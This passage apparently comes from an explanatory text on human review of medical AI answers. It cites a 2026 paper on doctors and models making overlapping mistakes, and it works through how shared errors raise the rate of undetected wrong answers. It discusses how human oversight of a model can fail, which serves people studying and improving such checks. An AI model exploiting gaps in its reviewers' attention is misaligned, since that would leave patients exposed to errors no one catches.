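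Even when a case reaches a person, the reviewer may make the same mistake as the model. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that doctors err more when they are tired and overestimate diagnoses they have seen recently, while a model's answer can change when the same facts come in a different order. This suggests that they make different errors, but a model trained on medical text written by people may also have learned their misleading habits of thought. If a model is wrong on 10% of cases and the reviewer misses a tenth of those errors, 1% of all cases end in an undetected error, but this rises to 5% if the reviewer misses half because the same cases mislead them both. The paper therefore recommends that each hospital measure the overlap by having doctors and the model judge the same cases.

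A reviewer who also checked a random sample of the answers the models agree on would catch some of the errors the models share, but not those the reviewer would make too.
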